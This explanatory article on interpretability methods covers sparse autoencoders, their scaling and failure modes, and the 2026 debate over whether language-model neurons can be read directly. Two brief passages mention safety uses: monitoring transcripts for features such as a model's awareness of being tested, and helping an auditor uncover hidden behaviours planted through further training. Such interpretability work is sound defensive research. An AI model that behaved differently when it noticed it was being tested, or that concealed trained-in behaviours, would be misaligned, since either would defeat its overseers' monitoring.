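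Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, going as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four situations are equally common, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model can predict that situation's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the others, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. The researchers gave up on preventing polysemanticity and tried to separate the features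 after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first while the first network's parameters stay fixed. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the list of activations it takes as input, and each unit in that layer is an entry in the learned dictionary. Papers often call the entries features as well, but researchers still have to test whether an entry matches anything the original network uses.

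Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)
x̂ = c + Σ f_i × d_i
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ f_i × |d_i|

The first line is the encoder. Entry i works like an ordinary ReLU neuron applied to the activations x, with weights e_i and bias b_i. Its output f_i is the entry's value, which is zero for most entries. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations by multiplying each entry's direction d_i by its value, summing the results, and adding a fixed list of numbers c.

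Training reduces the loss in the third line, averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active entries, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes |d_i|, the length of the entry's direction. Without it, training could avoid nearly all of the penalty by making all the values tiny and the directions long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The procedure requires no labelled data.

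For the two neurons above, a good dictionary has three entries with the directions A, B and C. When only A is present, setting their values to 1, 0 and 0 gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of λ. The autoencoder can lower the loss slightly by reducing the value of A's entry. If that value is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. The penalty therefore pushes the values of active entries below their true level, an effect known as shrinkage.

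A penalty on the number of active entries would not have this effect, but gradient descent can't use one, because a slight change in a value almost never changes the count. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k highest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then only has to reduce the reconstruction error, so it causes no shrinkage.

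### Naming and testing the entries

The autoencoder produces directions and values but no names. To label an entry, a person or a language model reads passages in which the entry is active and writes a short description. To check the description, a language model given no other information about the entry predicts where it will be active in new passages, and a program compares the predictions with the actual values.

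The small language model's dictionary entries were easier to describe than its neurons in both human and automated tests. One researcher scored a sample of both without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median entry scored 12 on a scale where the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. In another test, Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of entries and neurons to predict whether each made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

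A description of a feature can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every "stop" scored highly. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific.

Descriptions and predictions concern only when an entry is active. To test how an entry affects the network's output, researchers hold its value at zero or at an unusually high level during a forward pass and check whether the output changes as the label suggests. The autoencoder is not trained on the network's output, so this test is fairly independent.

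### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Anthropic and OpenAI increased the size of these dictionaries enormously within about eight months. The table compares three stages.

| | One-layer model (2023) | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP, 512 neurons | Residual stream, halfway through the model | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through |
| Largest dictionary | 131,072 entries | About 34 million | 16 million |
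| Entries never active in a large sample | 4% of a dictionary with 4,096 | 65% | 7% |
| Quality of the reconstruction | 79% of the MLP's benefit kept with 4,096 entries, 94.5% with 131,072 | At least 65% of the variance | Equal to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion lists of MLP activations. Their most detailed case is an entry for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the entry to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to the entry, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of languages. The researchers also found a very similar entry, with a correlation of 0.91, in a second model trained from a different random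 start.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They used dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, so it is hard to estimate how much compute the training took. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this entry at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

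Some entries represented more abstract concepts. One was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers held this entry at five times its maximum and asked the model for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the program as adding its inputs. Another entry was active on many kinds of programming errors. Raising it made the model predict an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault.

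These tests are good evidence that some entries correspond to things the model uses. But Templeton and colleagues chose the examples partly because they were easy to interpret, and they mainly checked that an entry's concept was present when the entry was active. They found it much harder to measure how often an entry stays inactive when its concept is present.

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of dictionary entries stopped activating during training when nothing was done to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary, mainly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training inactive entries to reconstruct part of the remaining error. They acknowledge that many entries, especially in GPT-4, still responded to more than one thing.

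### What the reconstruction leaves out

The last row of the table uses three different measures, which can't be compared directly. A share of variance describes how close the rebuilt activations are to the originals, but a small part of the activations may matter a great deal to the output. A more relevant test is to replace the original activations with the reconstruction, finish the forward pass and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

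How good a dictionary looks depends heavily on the measure used. In the one-layer model, using the 4,096-entry dictionary did 21% as much damage as removing the MLP. By a similar measure, which uses a residual stream set to zero as the baseline, the GPT-4 dictionary kept 98.2% of the residual stream's benefit. But zeroing a whole residual stream wrecks the model, and Gao and colleagues point out that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They therefore also measured the same dictionary in terms of training compute. With its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model that would take a tenth of GPT-4's compute to train.

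Neither figure measures how much of the model people understand, because a dictionary can rebuild activations from entries that nobody can describe. A stricter test replaces the entries' true values with values predicted from their descriptions. Gao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small, using simple descriptions made of short token patterns. The model still predicted text somewhat better than a model that predicts each token only from the one before it. Richer descriptions would probably do better, but the test is expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that having a large language model predict the values of 100,000 entries on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

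Some of the error may be impossible to remove by enlarging the dictionary. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors of many GPT-4 dictionaries. For 32 active entries per token, it comes to approximately

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where n is the number of entries, and an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activations. Going from 1 million to 16 million entries lowers the error only from about 0.36 to 0.30. Halving the first term takes a dictionary about 70 times as large, and the second term doesn't depend on n at all. Allowing more active entries lowers it a little. The remainder could be noise, or it could be structure that a sum of a few directions can't express.

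### Rare concepts and the cost of finding them

Formulas like this one are called scaling laws, and they help researchers decide how to use a fixed amount of compute. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. For autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the training loss fell steadily as compute grew, and the best number of entries rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. For those trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, so doubling the dictionary about tripled the compute needed for full training. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly for these models as the dictionary grows.

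Much of the need for more entries comes from rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-entry dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues also checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that common ones nearly always had an entry while rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of an entry when its frequency was close to one divided by the number of entries in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million entries in use, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to reach that point.

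If the pattern continues, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will take a dictionary with about a billion working entries. For a residual stream as wide as Kimi K3's, such a dictionary would have about 14 trillion weights, five times as many as the model has, and would cover only one layer. Templeton and colleagues thought Sonnet probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They expected that finding all of them in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing than training the model took.

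A dictionary may still contain the information about a concept that has no entry of its own. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone searching for New York City would find no single entry for it, and would have to know which entries to combine.

### Entries that split and absorb one another

Enlarging the dictionary also splits some of its existing entries into several. In the one-layer model, a dictionary with 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three. One mostly covered letters, another mostly covered digits, and the third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. In Sonnet, one entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

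Bricken and colleagues regard this splitting as fairly harmless. They suspect that networks contain clusters of closely related features, so a small dictionary gives a useful summary and a larger one adds detail. If they are right, researchers don't need to find a single correct number of entries. This view is less helpful for counting or listing all of a model's features, because the results depend on the size of the dictionary.

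Absorption does more damage. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry for words starting with S that fails to respond to "short" because a separate entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If the two directions are perpendicular and both have length 1, using both entries incurs a penalty of 2λ, whereas a single entry that points along their sum incurs only about 1.41λ and reconstructs the same activations. The entry for S then looks sensible in the passages where it is active, but anyone who used it as a detector would miss some words without knowing it.

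According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts often share fewer than half of their dictionary entries. Common and clear-cut entries tend to reappear, as do broad groups of related ones, while rare entries vary a lot. The close match for Arabic script may therefore make the method look better than it is. As with competing circuits for the same network, several dictionaries can fit the activations about equally well. Mathematicians have shown conditions under which only one dictionary can fit, but these require the directions to overlap very little, which is unlikely in a language model.

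Whether a rare entry is active can also depend on a text's wording. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same entries stayed active. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted an entry as rare if it was active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. With k = 32 active entries per token, a rare entry stayed active after a paraphrase 64.5% of the time on average, but with k = 128 it did so only 49.7% of the time. Reconstruction improved as k increased, so a researcher who judged the dictionaries by their error would have chosen the less reliable ones. Dictionary size made little difference. The entries most likely to drop out were those that had only just made it into the top k, where a slight change in wording can let another entry replace them. Some rare entries may legitimately track wording rather than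 meaning, but that wouldn't explain why more of them drop out as k increases.

### Dictionaries of random networks

If an autoencoder reveals what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on several versions with random weights, then had a language model label 100 entries from each dictionary and tested the labels on new text. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Reconstruction quality was often similar too.

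The most likely reason is that text is already sparse. Any particular word appears rarely, and a random network gives it similar activations each time, so the autoencoder can learn an entry for it. When the researchers replaced each token's list of numbers with new random numbers every time the token appeared, the labels did little better than chance.

The entries themselves did differ: those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had similarly found mostly single-token entries after shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. An entry for programming errors in several languages is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of the text alone. But an average labelling score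 can't show that a dictionary has found what the model learned, and Heap and colleagues recommend always reporting the score for a random network alongside it.

### Dictionaries against probes

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes trained on a model's activations detected harmful intent in users' messages better than classifiers built from dictionary entries, particularly for kinds of messages missing from the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Probes have an advantage when there are plenty of labelled examples, because training can find the best direction for the task and use information in the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

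With very few examples, however, dictionaries can outperform probes. Templeton and colleagues built simple probe directions for several concepts from the same handful of examples they had used to find the matching dictionary entries. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where the entries had succeeded. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods for studying a known concept, and dictionaries for finding out which concepts a model represents.

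How well dictionaries discover features is less clear. Templeton and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board, one of the few cases where researchers know what a complete dictionary should contain.

### Repairs and current uses

Most newer designs change the rule for which entries are active. Gated autoencoders use one calculation to decide whether an entry is active and another to set its value, which reduces shrinkage. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each entry. Batch TopK sets a total number of active entries for a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more of them than a simple one. These designs give better reconstructions for the same number of active entries, though none is best at everything, and Barez and colleagues caution that such gains don't reliably carry over to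 practical tasks.

Another repair, by Huang and colleagues, adds a training term that keeps an entry ranked above its closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. This raised the survival rate of rare entries by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little effect on the reconstruction. Other researchers have retrained the language model together with its dictionary while forcing the directions to be nearly perpendicular. That makes the entries easier to recover reliably but changes the model they are meant to explain. A 2026 study traced circuits in terms of neurons, which suggests that dictionaries may not always be necessary.

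Dictionaries remain in use despite these problems. The main public ones for models with more than 10 billion parameters are Gemma Scope and its 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, which cover Google's Gemma models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe how the company uses dictionaries in safety work. Researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important active entries, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then monitor other transcripts for the same entries, or use the entries to trace the steps behind an answer.

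The amount of output is a practical obstacle. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of entry values, and many entries concern grammar or word choice. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The most active entries in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active entry in the dictionary trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

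The averaged entries lose some detail. A language model given only the active entries picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the averaged dictionary and 95% of the time with the ordinary one, whose entries often correspond to exact phrases. But when the model compared the two sets of entries as descriptions of a turn, it chose the averaged set as more complete 77% of the time.

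## Reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because they could not describe most neurons. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons and reported that most of them can be described, at least when they are strongly active. If that is right, researchers could study the original network directly and avoid the dictionaries' reconstruction errors and unstable entries.

Goodfire, the company most associated with this claim, sells interpretability tools. Its research platform, Silico, costs $1,000 a month, according to the podcast notes for Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that networks are readable, but some of the supporting evidence comes from researchers outside the company.

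### Gated neurons and their two poles

The neurons in network A apply a ReLU to one weighted sum, so their activations are never negative. Most current language models use gated neurons, usually of a type called SwiGLU, which multiply two weighted sums:

g = w_gate · x
u = w_up · x
a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Here x is the list of numbers entering the MLP and a is the neuron's activation. SiLU, a smoother version of ReLU, barely changes a large positive number and turns a strongly negative one into almost zero. The first sum, g, therefore acts as a gate, and the second, u, determines the sign of the activation when the gate is open.

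| g | u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

The neuron then adds a × w_down to the residual stream, where w_down is its fixed list of output weights. Strongly positive and strongly negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles and describe each separately.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that each pole also has its own typical input. When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to g × u. It is strongly positive when g and u are both large, so the positive pole responds to the direction w_up + w_gate. The negative pole requires a large g and a strongly negative u, so it responds to w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that these directions are roughly perpendicular, so one neuron can respond to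 two unrelated things, one at each pole. Later layers can still distinguish them by the sign, but a researcher who ignored the sign would count the neuron as polysemantic.

### The argument that networks are already clean

Reading neurons directly looked least promising in 2023, when an OpenAI project had GPT-4 describe the neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. The team tested how well a model could predict each neuron's activations from its description. Even by the most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at Goodfire, has since changed his mind about neurons.

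In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field has misread its main evidence against neurons, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

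The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different measurements, so they are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied a different model, whose neurons had no gates, and used a weaker model to describe them. Its test was also harder, because predicting a neuron's activations from a description takes more than judging that its strong activations have one main job.

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as a rival to superposition for explaining mixed neurons. Under superposition, unrelated features share neurons because they rarely occur together, so the combinations are more or less arbitrary. Cammarata thinks a neuron starts by detecting one feature and repeatedly extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call "iy" and "do it yourself"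 unrelated.

Poor tools can also make a neuron seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things. One neuron in the audits responds to the Titanic, and a labelling tool listed several of its activations as unrelated. Many of them came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the text before each activation.

Much of Cammarata's case rests on InceptionV1, the image classifier that made polysemantic neurons famous. He now thinks its neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this for superposition and thought later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination,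 and that he knows of no other published example.

He then retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version were. This is his most persuasive evidence, because if the original had mixed its concepts for lack of neurons, a better architecture with no more neurons should not have fixed the problem so thoroughly. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a separate neuron for each kind.

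The weak point is that people can find a connection between almost any two things once they know that the same neuron responds to both. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, because if its second function grew out of the first, intermediate stages should appear. Cammarata says he has seen this pattern everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of the original InceptionV1. The distinction matters because a researcher who knows a neuron's main function has some chance of guessing a second one that grew out of it, but no chance of guessing an arbitrary one.

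The rest of a network could still use superposition even if its neurons were clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models close to full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, which would probably not be worth correcting. The widths of real models fit her claim that the stream needs compression more. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream only 4,096 numbers wide. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting up a model's weights that finds fewer working components in the MLPs than there are neurons. On her view, dictionaries trained on the residual stream would still be useful.

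### Removing the weak activations

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata among its authors. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. For each token, the experts that the router selects in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

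This result matters because weak activations are the hardest to describe. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If activations between those percentiles hardly affect the output, a description can safely ignore them. It is less clear whether 2.9% is small, because a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing most of a model's training compute, as OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 showed.

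Tigges and colleagues also counted a neuron's jobs differently. They traced which earlier neurons drove a given activation and which later ones it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the great majority of their effect. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Grouping by connections is less subjective than asking whether two passages seem related, although the researchers still have to decide how similar the connections must be.

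AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. Three of the results have quite different baselines:

| What the description was used for | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulating the neuron's strong activations token by token | Repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron | The most damage that could be repaired |
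| Writing text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than in any natural text | A sample of 10 billion tokens |

The first test is lenient because, as with dictionary entries, a description that is far too broad can still score well by separating the neuron's passages from random text. The second is more demanding because the model has to run on the simulated activations in place of the real ones. But it covers only strong activations, and its 73% is a share of the repairable damage, not all of it. In the third, a text that activates the neuron very strongly shows that the description identifies something that drives it, but doesn't rule out other causes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

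### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons list the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead interpreted each neuron's output weights with the Jacobian lens, a method for translating internal activations into words.

One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It activates on a question about a password-cracking tool, whose answer is John the Ripper, and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, whose answer is John. In both cases, the neuron's negative activation makes the model more likely to output "John". The questions have nothing else obvious in common, and an existing automatic description of the neuron did not capture the connection.

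Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The John neuron responds to unrelated inputs, but it doesn't count as such a case because it makes the same contribution each time. The result therefore suggests that some neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs have a simple effect, but it doesn't confirm that 90% of poles have one main function.

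The two researchers also tested two other common objections to reading neurons directly. The first is that the same concept might look different in every layer, but when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second is that no single neuron stores a fact. They agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but they found that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread across neurons and still be readable.

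The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Neurons thus have much the same strengths and weaknesses as dictionaries. Both work without labelled data but usually perform worse than methods that use it, and neurons also need no extra training.

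### Circuits made of neurons

Months before Goodfire's essay, researchers at Transluce and Stanford questioned whether dictionaries were necessary for finding circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do".

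They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the preference for the right verb, kept the highest-ranking neurons, and set all the others to their average activation. If the kept neurons form a good circuit, the preference should survive this, and it should disappear when the circuit's neurons are set to their averages instead. About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, so the neuron circuits were as small as those built from dictionary entries.

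Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because they used a poor version of the alternative, which treated each number in the MLP's output as a unit. By that stage, the MLP's second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and the individual numbers have no special role. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap.

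Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their automatic procedure selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for capitals, and one that promotes the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activations of any group altered the top answer, except for the group representing the concept of a state. For most questions in a set of 50 like this one, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

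These interventions are good evidence that the neurons do what their labels suggest. But the simple explanation covers only 23 neurons chosen by hand. It leaves out the other 234 that the procedure selected, and the whole model has about 459,000 neurons.

### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

To find out what dictionaries add, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The transcoders were trained on language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

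Many of the dictionary entries were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In late layers, these copies made up about half of the entries active at any time, and sometimes more. They were also the most reliable entries. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from two random starts, copies of neurons usually made up more than half of the entries that appeared in both. Even with a million entries in the dictionary, only about 22,000 recurred, slightly more than the 20,480 neuron poles in the layer. This may explain much of the instability other researchers had found in dictionaries.

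Neurons did worse on some measures. Transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately than neurons did. Neurons preserved the model's predictions better, but only after the researchers had trained a small correction for them. Dictionaries were also much better at isolating specific two-word phrases. In 75.6% of cases, the dictionary entry that best detected a phrase was most strongly active on that phrase, while for neurons the share was close to zero.

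Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and none dedicated to the colour. Transcoder entries that combined two to four neurons represented the colour more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

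### Larger models use a smaller share but more neurons

The sparsity figures in Goodfire's technical paper come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reports a similar test of 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9%, Goodfire's figure, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

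The share of neurons needed per token fell with model size in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
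| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Which trend matters depends on the purpose. The falling share means that a larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons on any one token, which helps someone who wants to know what a particular neuron is for. Someone who wants to account for a whole prediction has to deal with the number of neurons involved. Reading one label per second for 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token, but reading the complete log of a 27-billion-parameter model at the same speed would take about 1,700 years per token.

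The test also weakens the argument for ignoring all but the strongest activations. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on a typical token, the average neuron matters on about a fifth of all tokens. That is much more than the top and bottom 3% of activations, where Tigges and colleagues found most of the influence in their model. The evidence for discarding weak activations looks considerably better for mixtures of experts than for dense models, although Cammarata thinks the two are about equally readable.

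Even for Goodfire's own model, the share of neurons kept depends on which ones are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of layer by layer within the chosen experts, reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

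Some of the apparent tidiness may also come from the router. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so it can look selective because its inputs are alike. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so it is unknown whether the result applies there. A planned second study will label neurons to test the 90% claim itself.

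### Thresholds and test texts

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the layer, on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what the auditor counts as one thing, such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts once or twice. In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but kept one because early readers felt lost without it.

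Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect of the threshold more systematically by testing how easily a judge could distinguish the passages that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder entries on the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder entries' scores when the passages came from the full range of activations. Goodfire argues that the weaker activations have little effect on the model. This argument depends on the removal experiments, which are less favourable for dense models.

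*DUNE* (2026), a paper on splitting polysemantic neurons into simpler subunits, gives examples of how a single label can miss part of what a neuron responds to. One neuron in the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 responds to web-page styling and conversational prose. Another responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet scored 0.93 on an automated test of interpretability. The paper examines three neurons in detail, and its method split each into 19 to 24 subunits. Cammarata might expect coarse neurons in this model, the smallest Gemma 3, but mathematical notation and everyday prose are hard to describe as one coarse concept.

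Another problem is that descriptions based on ordinary text may fail in unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to interpret models largely to predict how they will behave in such situations. The post recommends tests on gibberish, strange tokens known to make models misbehave, system prompts, malicious prompts, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than just reading the prompt would.

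Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Finding that a description still holds on a different dataset would be much stronger evidence for it than a higher score on the original dataset.

### From readable neurons to an understood network

Some readers called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year, while others dismissed it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the modular-addition network, also disputes the essay's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*.

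Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because Hilton's figure concerns the workings of a whole model and Cammarata's counts the parts that have a recognisable job. Every transistor in the MOS 6502 chip has a recognisable job as a simple switch, but knowing that doesn't explain how the chip works. Labelling a neuron "Colorado" is far more informative than calling a transistor a switch, because the label relates the neuron to the subject of the text. The label still doesn't explain how the model combines Colorado with everything else it is processing.

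The figure also covers only neurons in MLPs, so even a complete set of descriptions would not explain why attention moved information from one word to another.

Kimi K3 has 92 layers, each with 896 experts of 3,072 neurons, for a total of about 253 million neurons and twice as many poles. If the percentages for Qwen3-32B held for this model, between 10 and 20 million poles would remain unexplained. No one could read the descriptions of the rest, so Cammarata expects AI agents to do much of the experimental work.

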